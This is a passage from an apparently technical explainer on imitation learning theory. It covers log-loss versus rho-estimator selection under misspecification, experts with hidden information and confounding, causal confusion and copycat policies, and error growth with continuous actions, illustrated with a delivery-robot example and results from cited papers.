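A learner that minimises log loss nevertheless prefers B. During an alarm, A gives each of the expert's actions probability 1/4, so its log loss is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ per step and 139 over the whole run. On a wet floor, B's log loss is only $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$. Averaged over all runs, the loss is 0.069 for A and 0.015 for B. The robot can lose only one parcel in an alarm run, but the log loss for that run grows with every step. If runs were ten times as long, the learner would still choose B even if it fumbled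 on ten times as many wet floors.

More demonstrations make the learner more likely to pick B, the wrong choice. With 1,479 runs, there is a 48% chance that none includes an alarm, in which case A has no loss and the learner picks it. With 10,000 runs, the learner picks B about 96% of the time.

In the general result, the best policy has squared distance $\varepsilon^2$, while minimising log loss returns a policy with squared distance at least a constant times $\min(1, \varepsilon^2 H)$. For $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the minimum is 0.1. The robot example reaches 0.015 rather than 0.1 because of the constant. If A gave probability 0 to an action the expert takes, a single alarm would make A's loss infinite, and there would be no limit on how much worse the learner's choice could be.

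### A tournament between policies

The *$\rho$-estimator*, which the statisticians Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and Mathieu Sart developed, avoids this problem by limiting how much a single run can count. It compares the policies in pairs. For each recorded run, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that a policy and its rival give to all of the expert's actions in that run. The policy's penalty is

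$$\frac{\sqrt q - \sqrt p}{\sqrt q + \sqrt p},$$

which always lies between $-1$ and 1. The learner adds up the penalties over all runs, finds each policy's worst total against any rival, and returns the policy whose worst total is lowest.

In 10,000 runs of the example, policy A loses one point on each of about five alarms. It gains 0.0557 points over B on each of about 690 wet floors, or about 38 points in total, so A scores higher overall.

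Rohatgi and colleagues apply this estimator to imitation learning and prove that its approximation factor is a constant independent of the horizon. The estimator needs neither a model of the world nor further access to the expert. The constant in their proof is 68, and the statistical term is $192\sqrt2\,\ln(4|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, which for the robot falls to 0.05 at about 409,000 runs. These figures are probably pessimistic, but with them the proven advantage appears only in long runs. Computation is the larger obstacle, because the learner has to search over pairs of policies and multiply probabilities over whole runs, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for a large neural network.

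### Repairing log loss

For ordinary log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove an approximation factor of order $H\ln W/\delta$, where $W$ is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to the probability a policy in the class gives it ($W = 4$ in the alarm example). The $1/\delta$ appears because one unlucky recording can change which policy the method selects.

An engineer can remove the $1/\delta$ factor by splitting the demonstrations into parts, training a separate policy by log loss on each of half the parts, and using the other half to choose among the policies with a $\rho$-estimator tournament. If each policy independently has an even chance of being good, the probability that eight policies are all bad is 1/256. A tournament among eight policies takes little computation.

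The other removes the dependence on $W$, but requires the probability that the expert's policy gave each recorded action. This is realistic when the expert is itself a neural network. The learner mixes a very small share of the expert's probability into each candidate policy's before taking the logarithm, so no recorded action can have infinite loss.

With both changes, the factor is about $H$, up to logarithms. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that when each step has its own rule, no method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step can do better. In an example similar to the one in their proof, the expert types the same secret 100-bit string in every run, and each run starts with a random 100-bit prompt. The rule that the learner picks for each step contains a guess at the whole secret string. The rule types an error symbol if the bits typed so far disagree with the guess or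 if the prompt equals the guess. Otherwise, it types the next bit of the guess.

The best policy uses the true string at every step, so it fails on only one prompt. A learner that fits one step at a time has only the first $h$ bits when it chooses the rule for step $h$, so it has to guess the rest. Half the time, the next bit contradicts the guess and the learner needs a new one. It uses 50.5 different guesses on average, and each adds a prompt on which the policy fails. Unlimited data doesn't help, and the result also applies to some interactive methods that train one step at a time.

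In this construction the best policy fails with probability $2^{-100}$, so even failing 50 times as often would be unnoticeable. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave finding a stronger construction as an open problem. The alarm example is more worrying in practice because its misfit is ordinary in size, but it applies only to log loss.

### The price in computation

A method that considers whole runs might still be both accurate and fast. To test this, Rohatgi and colleagues study *autoregressive linear models*, in which the probability of the next action is proportional to $\exp(\langle\theta,\phi\rangle)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the sequence so far and $\theta$ is a list of weights to learn. The last layer of a language model has this form. When the class contains the expert, minimising log loss learns these models efficiently.

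When the policy class does not contain the expert, the presumed difficulty of a cryptography problem called *learning parity with noise* limits efficient learning. In this problem, the learner receives random bit strings, each labelled by whether the bits in a secret subset of positions add up to an odd or an even number, but some labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that finding the subset takes close to exponential time. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of $e^{(\log H)^{1-c}}$ for a constant $c > 0$, which grows more slowly than every power of $H$. This holds even if the learner may return a policy from outside the class. The result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$, and it doesn't cover learners who know the expert's action probabilities.

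With only two actions, a learner can get a better factor by using more computation. The algorithm cuts each run into blocks of $K$ steps and learns each block as a unit, using a relaxed form of the $\rho$-estimator. Its factor is of order $H/K$, and for any fixed $K$ it runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial grows very quickly. For $H = 100$, $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 0.05, with features and weights of length at most 1, the formula gives a requirement of about $10^{67}$ runs even if every hidden constant is 1. Many robot policies already predict several actions at a time. The analysis gives a reason this might help but doesn't provide a usable guarantee for those policies.

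### Three measures of the same misfit

Foster and colleagues largely set misspecification aside, but they do prove that log loss tolerates misfit with no factor of $H$. The results are compatible because they measure misfit by the *$\chi^2$ divergence* between distributions over runs,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\mathbb{P}\,\|\,\mathbb{Q}) = \sum_\tau \frac{\mathbb{P}(\tau)^2}{\mathbb{Q}(\tau)} - 1.$$

This is enormous if a policy gives very little probability to runs the expert sometimes produces. The alarm example shows how much the choice of measure matters.

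| Measure | Policy A (fails in alarms) | Policy B (fumbles on wet floors) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries lost | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Error per step | 0.038% | 0.014% |
| $\chi^2$ divergence from the expert | $8\times10^{56}$ | 0.017 |

B is the best policy in the class under $\chi^2$ divergence, so minimising log loss correctly selects it. The misfit of the class by this measure is 0.017, the learner's squared Hellinger distance is 0.015, and the error has not grown with the horizon. Under Hellinger distance, however, A is the best policy, and selecting B makes the error 15 times larger than it would be with A.

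Error per step is also lower for B, because B makes at most one mistake in a run. The classical conversion multiplies this error by $H$, which for B gives 1.4%, exactly the share of deliveries it loses. The horizon is therefore implicit in the $\chi^2$ divergence, explicit in the bound from per-step error, and part of the approximation factor for Hellinger distance. A claim that a method "avoids compounding errors under misspecification" means little without a stated measure of misspecification.

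All three measures are also independent of rewards, so they include differences that do no harm. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller student trained on its answers, using 840 answers from each model to AIME mathematics competition problems. The answer lengths alone show that the distance between the two distributions is at least 30%, so a bound based on distance can't rule out a loss of 30 percentage points, even though the student scored only 5.5 points lower.

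### When the expert's methods are out of reach

When the policy class does not contain the expert, demonstrations can also be uninformative. Suppose the expert takes the lift in 99% of runs and the ramp in 1%, but the robot can't press lift buttons. A policy that always takes the ramp would deliver every parcel, but only the ramp runs show how to use it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to this scarcity, here by a factor of 100. Their proof uses tasks with a single decision, so compounding errors do not cause the increase.

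An expert who scores the learner's attempts could remove this bottleneck, but only if the scores favour successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with actions that are points $(x, y)$ in a plane, where an action succeeds if $y \ge 0$. The expert's actions scatter around $(-2, 2)$. If the learner's actions must be centred on a point with $x = 0$, it imitates the expert best by centring them on $(0, 2)$, and succeeds 97.7% of the time. If the centre must instead have $y = x$, the closest imitation is centred on $(0, 0)$ and succeeds half the time, although centring on $(2, 2)$ would have worked. In general, the expert's scores must agree with the reward, or disagree only in ways that the learner can't act on.

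*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that, in general, if the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, being able to ask for the expert's value $Q_h(x,a)$ of any action in any state does not improve the learner's statistical guarantee. For 100-step runs and $2^{100}$ policies, the learner needs on the order of $2^{100}$ queries to the expert or the environment in the worst case.

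### Learning which mistakes are costly

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* what extra assumption makes interaction useful. Suppose a 100-bit policy can store the correct turn at the copy room or the stairwell, but not both. The two turns are equally common, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one. A robot that tries both mistakes finds that a wrong turn at the copy room leads back to the corridor, while a wrong turn at the stairwell leads to places the expert never goes.

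The GUITAR algorithm uses this kind of evidence without asking the expert for labels. It learns a reward function that scores the expert's recorded states and actions above the learner's, then improves the policy against that reward by trial and error, and repeats the two steps. To avoid searching the whole state space, the learner starts practice from states in the recordings instead of from the beginning of a run.

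The extra assumption concerns how flexible the policy class is. At the expert's states, compare the improvement available from choosing the best action in every state with the improvement that a single policy in $\Pi$ can achieve. The *policy completeness error* $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is the largest average difference, over every current policy and every reward function under consideration. With unlimited demonstrations and up to one point per step, the performance gap after $m$ rounds is at most

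$$H\varepsilon_\Pi + H^2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{m}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error of the policy search and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward functions. More practice shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the first term grows only linearly with the horizon. However, a 100-step run can earn at most 100 points, so the bound is already vacuous at $\varepsilon_\Pi = 1$. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 points, $\varepsilon_\Pi$ must be 0.05 or less, which an engineer cannot easily check because $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is a maximum over all policies and rewards. The researchers also concede that their condition does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, for example at the edge of a cliff.

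The states from which the learner starts practising also matter. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. The theory supports starting from states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out, even if that policy is worse than the expert.

In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR, which started practice from states along a route the robot could follow, was the only interactive method that solved the task. It also learned faster than the other methods when a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the maze. In other tests, the learner's limbs differed in length and range from the expert's. GUITAR learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning, which starts every attempt from the beginning, while cloning did consistently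 poorly. These comparisons favour GUITAR because its practice states came from an optimal policy for the restricted robot, and an engineer who already had that policy would have little need to train another. The method also requires placing the robot in chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but slow with a physical robot.

### Signs that the class is too small

If the expert is deterministic, an engineer can measure the share of recorded runs in which the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert at least once. If the policy class contains the expert, this share should fall towards zero on held-out runs as demonstrations accumulate. If it levels off above zero, at about the same value on training and held-out runs, the class may be too small. A low share on training runs and a high share on held-out runs suggests that there are too few demonstrations.

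Noise in the expert's actions and poor optimisation can cause the same plateau. The engineer can check for noise by showing the expert the same situation several times and seeing whether its actions vary. To check the optimisation, the engineer can have the learner copy a policy known to be in the class. Zhang and colleagues made in-class experts by improving the student's own base model with reinforcement learning, on an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. Students fine-tuned on these experts' answers matched the experts' performance, and on-policy distillation added nothing. On the puzzle and the school mathematics problems, students trained on solutions from outside the class fell well short. The in-class experts had started from the same weights as the students, which makes them easier to copy for reasons besides class membership and may explain part of the contrast.

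Another test is to enlarge the network and change nothing else. If the plateau drops, the smaller policy class was part of the reason it was high.

Finally, the engineer can rank several trained policies by average log loss and by the share of held-out runs that each matches from start to finish. In the alarm example, B has the lower log loss, but A matches 99.95% of runs and B only 98.6%. The engineer should then find the runs that contribute most to A's loss. If they are a few rare cases, it is better to keep A and have a person take over during alarms.

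## Experts who see what the learner cannot

Khardon's theorem applies to environments where most of the state is hidden, provided the expert chose its actions from the same measurements the learner receives. Often the expert had more information. A human expert standing in a building sees more than the robot's camera records, and engineers sometimes train an expert in simulation with access to the full state, then use it to teach a policy that receives only images.

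### Two corridors and a radio

Suppose the delivery robot's route splits into two corridors at a junction. One corridor is blocked in every run, each equally often, but the blockage is round a bend, so the camera view is the same either way. The expert hears over the radio which corridor is open, always takes it, and delivers 90% of parcels. The recordings contain the camera images and the expert's actions, but not the radio messages.

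The equality of run probabilities in Khardon's proof requires the next observation to have the same probability, given the recorded history, whoever is acting. Write $u$ for what only the expert knows. In the expert's runs,

$$P(x_{h+1} \mid x_1,a_1,\dots,x_h,a_h) = \sum_u P(u \mid x_1,a_1,\dots,x_h,a_h)\,P(x_{h+1} \mid x_1,a_1,\dots,x_h,a_h,u).$$

The expert's actions depend on $u$, so they affect the first factor and the equality fails. The left corridor is open with probability 1 after the expert turns left, but with probability 1/2 after the robot does, because the robot's choice carries no information about the blockage.

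Including $u$ in the description of each run restores it. For a deterministic expert, the rest of the proof then holds, so a policy that matches every action in 1,479 runs still has the usual guarantee, whatever the expert was listening to. But such a policy is unlikely to exist. At the junction, a deterministic rule that uses only the camera agrees with the expert in half of the runs, and the argument can guarantee a delivery rate of at most 40%.

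The guarantee for log loss does fail here. When the expert and the learner have the same observations, a policy that matches the expert's action frequencies after every history also matches the expert's distribution of runs. In this example, a robot that turns left half of the time matches the expert's frequencies at the junction exactly, so no other camera-based policy has a lower expected log loss there. But half of the robot's runs end at a blockage.

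| Policy | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|
| Expert with the radio | 90% |
| Picks a corridor at random and never turns back | 45% |
| Turns back at a blockage, then picks at random again | 65% |
| Turns back at a blockage and remembers which corridor it was | 85% |

The last two rows assume that the robot has time for one detour and delivers 80% of parcels when it takes one. More demonstrations won't raise the delivery rate from 45% to 85%, because the expert never enters a blocked corridor and so never shows how to leave one. No policy without the radio can gain the last five percentage points, because its first guess is wrong half of the time.

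### When a hidden cause is harmless

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses two driving examples to show which hidden causes matter. In both, the learner has drone footage of one car following another, and the highest score is $\alpha$.

In the first example, an unrecorded quirk makes the driver accelerate 90% of the time, and the score depends only on whether the car accelerates. The driver and a clone that accelerates at random 90% of the time both average $0.9\alpha$.

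In the second, the front car slows down half the time. The driver sees its tail light, accelerates exactly when the front car isn't slowing, and always scores $\alpha$. The drone doesn't record the tail light, so the clone accelerates at random, half the time, and averages $0.5\alpha$.

The quirk affects only the expert's action, while the front car's braking affects both the action and its result. A hidden variable that affects both is called an *unobserved confounder*. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that copying the expert's action frequencies earns exactly the expert's expected reward if there are no unobserved confounders and the learner's inputs include every recorded variable on which the expert's action depends. The theorem assumes those frequencies are known, so it does not cover errors from having too few demonstrations.

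Recorded outcomes can sometimes reveal a confounder. If the robot's corridors are blocked half of the time but the expert never meets a blockage in 200 demonstrations, the expert must have known which corridors were clear.

### Copying the previous action

Extra inputs can harm a learned policy even when nothing is hidden from the learner. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light and be wrong only when the driver first brakes. Once the network is driving, the light stays off, so the car never brakes.

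The previous action is a similar cue. If the expert changes action at five steps of a 100-step run, the rule "repeat the previous action" is right at 95% of steps. On held-out demonstrations, it beats a camera-based rule that is right at 92%, but in deployment a robot following it never changes action and hits the first wall. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and proposes a fix that doesn't require access to the environment during training.

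De Haan and colleagues added a symbol for the previous action to the screen in the game Pong. The network trained with the symbol had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving simulation in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. But the network with past positions drove only 54% as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, although the collision counts varied widely.

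The repeating rule doesn't match any complete run, so the Occam learner would discard it after one demonstration.

To correct a policy that relies on the wrong inputs, de Haan and colleagues look for the inputs that the expert uses. They train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then compare subsets by querying the expert or by running the policies and adding up their rewards. In two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. In the Atari games, trial runs helped but expert queries did not. The method also needs inputs that represent causes and side effects separately, which raw pixels don't.

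*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find misleading inputs, without querying an expert or using rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of where a human demonstrator was looking.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Memory can substitute for the radio, because a robot that remembers meeting a blockage can infer which corridor is open. But a cloned policy can misuse its memory. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this failure in *sequence models*, networks such as language models that predict the next item of a sequence from all the earlier ones.

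In the expert's recordings, an action $a$ is evidence about $u$. After the action and the observation $o$ that follows it, the correct inference is

$$P(u \mid a, o) \propto P(u)\,P(a \mid u)\,P(o \mid u, a).$$

When the model chooses the action without knowing $u$, the middle factor should disappear:

$$P(u \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(u)\,P(o \mid u, a).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action set independently of $u$. A model trained only to predict the recordings applies the first formula to its own actions. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. At the junction, such a model would pick the left corridor at random and then infer that it must be open.

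The simulation uses five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the imitator tries a machine and wins nothing, the odds that this machine is best, compared with any rival, should be divided by three. But the first formula also multiplies them by six, because an expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best, so the odds double after a failure.

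In three simulated runs of 20 rounds, the imitator that used the first formula settled on a wrong machine twice. With the second formula, it mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs. These calculations used exact probabilities, so more data would not have helped.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar problem over 2,000 steps. In one setting, the cloned policy repeated its first random choice and was right only one time in five. In others it matched the expert, and a small change in the expert's error rate or the reliability of the feedback could switch it between these outcomes. Cloning worked with a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes. The slot machine example shows why. If the expert chose the best machine 36% of the time and each of the others 16%, choosing a machine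 would multiply the odds that it was the best by only 2.25, and a failure would more than cancel that increase.

The effect is small when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues argue that when they don't, even a data set containing every possible sequence is not enough, because it doesn't show what the expert would have done, with the same $u$, after the learner's mistake. Their solution is to have an expert who knows $u$ label the learner's own runs, much as in DAgger. They describe learning from fixed recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

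### Matching the observations

The simplest fix is to record the radio messages and give them to the robot. If the robot won't have a radio in deployment, the expert can switch theirs off and drive by the camera feed. The demonstrations will then include blockages, detours and returns to the junction. The expert will deliver fewer parcels, perhaps 85%, but the Occam bound will again apply to any policy class that contains the expert's new policy.

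If the expert needs the extra information, the robot can combine memory with expert labels on its own runs. After the robot guesses wrong, an expert with the radio labels the blocked corridor with "back" and then the junction with the other direction. A policy with memory can learn the 85% strategy from these labels.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, as runs become very long, this approach's average loss per step falls to at most the learner's eventual imitation error times a version of the recoverability constant $\mu$. Early errors do not affect this bound. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, and in some problems the loss is that large. For the interactive learner to match the expert, the history must eventually reveal the hidden fact, and early mistakes must be reversible. We can conclude little from the theorem about a 100-step delivery in which the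 robot has time for only one detour.

Labels from a better-informed expert also don't teach the robot to look for information. If a notice board near the junction lists the closed corridors, an expert with a radio never visits it, so the robot never learns to go there from the labels. An expert who drove the robot using only its camera feed would have a reason to read the board.

Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of such labels in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. In their task, a robot arm blocks the camera's view as it pushes objects aside to reach a target. The student policy has a memory and a plan computed from an unobstructed first image, while the teacher sees every object throughout.

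| Policy, on 511 simulated test scenes | Teacher labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the full state | – | 96.7% |
| Student cloned from the teacher's runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Student cloned from more of the teacher's runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Student trained on states from student runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Student after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Most of the cloned student's 30-point deficit came from the choice of training states, since changing only those recovered 21 points. The unavoidable loss from the hidden objects is probably no more than the six points left after DAgger. Removing the student's recurrent memory lowered its success from 90.7% to 85.8%.

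On a real robot arm, the student succeeded in 90% of 40 trials and the teacher in 95%. The teacher had to withdraw the arm about 17 times per trial to see everything, and took 193 seconds on average, compared with 67 for the student.

### Choosing inputs with a causal graph

An engineer who knows which variables affect which others can draw a *causal graph*, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and use it to decide which inputs are safe. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, give the example of a four-legged robot in a windy maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. The wind also makes the goal harder to reach. Among runs with the same compass reading, the robot's heading is correlated with the wind, so a policy that uses the compass learns a link between the expert's turns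 and the wind. That policy turns into walls when the wind changes, so the compass should be left out of the inputs.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm for choosing a policy's inputs from a causal graph. For each action, the algorithm searches for inputs that block every non-causal link between the action and the outcome. It also allows an early action to be confounded if later actions make its effect irrelevant. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that when suitable inputs exist for every action, cloning the expert using those inputs achieves the expert's expected reward in every environment consistent with the graph.

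In their simulations, with 10,000 random worlds for each of four small graphs, the average gap was at most 0.05% with the selected inputs and up to 0.27% with simpler choices. Even for the graph that rules out an exact match, ordinary cloning had an average gap of only 0.19%. So confounding can halve the score, as in the tail light example, but often lowers it only slightly.

Checking a graph over thousands of steps is impractical, so Tagor and colleagues choose the inputs from a short sliding window. This is valid if influences reach back only a limited number of steps and the same causal structure repeats throughout the run. Cloning with these inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps, 71.2% in one that takes about 700, and 30.8% in a humanoid task of more than 1,000. Their two new algorithms, which use the same inputs but also train in the environment,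 averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate across all tasks, while methods that ignored the causal structure scored near zero.

The researchers knew the graph because they designed the confounding, whereas an engineer working on a real building would have to supply it. The hidden conditions also changed between recording and testing, which made misleading inputs especially harmful. In the maze example, the learner can't observe the robot's heading, so the condition for an exact match fails and the learner's success is an experimental finding without a guarantee.

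### Old history as an instrument

Some disturbances are hidden from the expert too. Suppose the robot steers continuously, and a draught that lasts a few steps pushes both the robot and its steering to the left. Because the same draught caused both, the recordings will contain too much leftward steering when the robot is left of centre, and a cloned policy will copy this bias.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate the two kinds of hidden variable. The recorded action is

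$$a_t = \pi^\star(x_t, u_t) + \epsilon_t,$$

where the expert knows $u_t$ and nobody knows the disturbance $\epsilon_t$. Let $h_t$ be the recorded history up to step $t$. If disturbances die out within $k$ steps, the older history $h_{t-k}$ carries no information about $\epsilon_t$. Averaging over everything that happened since then removes the bias, and the policy $\pi$ to be learned satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_{t-k}] = \mathbb{E}[\pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}].$$

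Economists call a variable like $h_{t-k}$ an *instrument*. It helps predict the input but is unrelated to the hidden disturbance. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise during holidays. A seller who looks only at past sales might conclude that higher prices attract customers. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly.

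The DML-IL algorithm first learns to predict the recent history and the current action from the older history, then fits a policy to these predictions. Shao and colleagues, who developed it, prove an upper bound on the performance gap. DML-IL also outperformed earlier causal methods in simulations of ticket pricing and locomotion. The method requires that the disturbance add to the action and that the engineer know $k$ or an upper limit for it. A larger $k$ makes the method less precise, because older history predicts the present less well.

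The method corrects for the draught, but it can't supply the information the expert gets from the radio. It aims to learn the average action the expert would intend, given the recorded history. If the expert steers 30 degrees left in half of the runs and 30 degrees right in the other half, that average is straight ahead, into the wall between the two corridors.

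## Continuous actions and physical systems

Until now, the delivery robot has chosen among four directions at each step. Many robots instead output real numbers, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Two policies almost never output exactly the same number, so the bounds for discrete actions, including those for log loss, gave no useful guarantee for the simulated walker, Walker2d.

### Why exact agreement is out of reach

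Suppose the expert's steering angle depends on one measurement between 0 and 1, and changes by at most one unit per unit of that measurement. A learner that sees $n$ noiseless examples can interpolate between them with an error of order $1/n$, so a thousand examples bring the learned angle to within about a thousandth of the expert's. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, however large $n$ is, we should still expect the learned angle to differ from the expert's with probability 1.

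The probability $\rho$ of a difference somewhere in a run is therefore 1, so the bound $R\rho$ is vacuous. The Occam bound still applies in principle. If the expert steered by one of $2^{100}$ exact formulas, a formula that matched 1,479 runs would have the usual guarantee. But a human expert doesn't steer by one of these formulas, so no policy in the class would match even one run.

A guarantee has to use the distance between the learned policy's action and the demonstrator's. It also needs a score that changes gradually with the robot's position and actions, such as how close the robot stays to the middle of a corridor. Scoring only success or failure doesn't work, because a difference of one millimetre can determine whether a wheel catches on a door frame. The remaining question is whether small differences in steering stay small over a whole run.

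### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Let $x_t$ be the robot's distance in centimetres from the middle of the corridor, and $u_t$ its steering correction. A simple model of its movement is

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t.$$

If two runs use the same corrections but start 1 cm apart, the gap between them after $t$ steps is $a^t$ cm.

| | Gap after 10 steps | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 100 steps if each step adds 1 cm |
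|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 0.35 cm | 0.00003 cm | 10 cm |
| $a = 1.05$ | 1.6 cm | 131 cm | 26 m |

A system is *exponentially stable* if the effects of all disturbances fade in this way. Formally, there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\lambda < 1$ such that any two runs, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$, satisfy

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\lambda^t\|x_1-x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

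The constant $C$ allows a gap to grow for a while before it shrinks.

This is *open-loop* stability, because nobody reacts to where the robot goes. A policy that does react can change whether the system is stable. If the expert steers back by $u_t = -b\,x_t$, each step multiplies the gap by $a-b$. With $b = 0.15$, the expert turns an unstable 1.05 into a stable 0.9, which makes the system stable in *closed loop*. A learner that steers away from the middle by $u_t = 0.2\,x_t$ instead turns a stable 0.9 into an unstable 1.1.

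If the learner's closed loop is stable, small errors do little harm. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $C(2+L)/(1-\lambda)$ times the learner's total action error on the expert's states, where $L$ bounds how quickly the learner's action changes with the state. With $C = L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, that factor is 30, regardless of the horizon. But if the expert always drives exactly along the middle, the demonstrations don't reveal $b$, so they may not be enough to determine which reactions are safe.

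### Exponential error in a stable world

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns problems that look easy because the dynamics and the expert are deterministic and smooth, and the system is exponentially stable with or without the expert. The learner may use any offline algorithm, including one that is given the cost function, but it must return a "simple" policy. Such a policy has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state.

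Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations. For every learner restricted to simple policies, some problem in the family has an expected extra cost of at least

$$c\,\min\left\{1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $L$ and $M$ limit the first and second derivatives of the policy. For $H = 100$, $1.05^H$ is 131. If $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, one of the rates the theorem covers, offsetting that factor takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. For 200 steps, it takes about 300 million times as many.

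The proof uses two worlds that the demonstrations can't tell apart. Each has a sideways offset $s$ and a second quantity $v$, which we can think of as drift. With one of the parameter values that the construction allows, the worlds are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{World 1:}\quad & s' = 1.25s + 0.375v + u_1, & v' &= -0.375s + 0.5v + u_2,\\
\text{World 2:}\quad & s' = -0.9375s + 0.375v + u_1, & v' &= 0.5v + u_2.
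\end{aligned}$$

The expert in world 1 uses $u_1 = -1.25s - 0.375v$ and $u_2 = 0.375s$. The expert in world 2 uses $u_1 = 0.9375s - 0.375v$ and $u_2 = 0$. Both experts cancel any offset in one step and let the drift halve. If a demonstration starts with $s = 0$, $s$ stays at 0, so in both worlds the recordings show only $u_1 = -0.375v$ and a shrinking $v$.

A smooth learner that copies this must use something close to $u_1 = c_s s - 0.375v$, and the data do not determine $c_s$. The offset is multiplied at every step by $1.25 + c_s$ in world 1 and by $c_s - 0.9375$ in world 2. It shrinks in world 1 only if $c_s$ is below $-0.25$, and in world 2 only if $c_s$ is above $-0.0625$. The best compromise is $c_s \approx -0.156$, but the offset still grows by 9.4% per step in both worlds, so an offset of 1 mm becomes 7.8 m after 100 steps.

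World 1 is stable without any control, even though it multiplies the offset by 1.25, because the offset changes the drift and the drift pushes the offset back. A learner that copies the expert's $-0.375v$ cancels the push that kept the world stable. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. The term $1/(ML^2)$ accounts for learners that deviate from the expert in this way.

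The proof still needs a source for the initial offset. Half of the runs start in a separate region, where the expert's first action has to cancel a complicated function of the state. The expert cancels it exactly and lands at $s = v = 0$. The learner has only an estimate of the function, so it lands at an offset of about $\varepsilon_n$, in a state that no demonstration visited.

The learner's ignorance of the dynamics is essential, because a learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that are stable under them.

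### What changes under other assumptions

A policy that isn't simple can avoid this particular problem. Suppose a single offset follows $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + u_t$, where the sign is fixed but unknown. Any smooth deterministic policy lets the offset grow by at least 5% per step for one of the signs, so 0.001 becomes at least 0.13 after 100 steps. A policy that chooses between $u_t = 1.05\,x_t$ and $u_t = -1.05\,x_t$ with equal probability at each step has a 50% chance of reducing the offset to zero, where it stays, and otherwise multiplies it by 2.1. Starting from 0.001, the expected error, capped at 1, never exceeds 0.0016. A policy that alternates between the two actions reaches zero within two steps, and one with memory can infer the sign from a single step.

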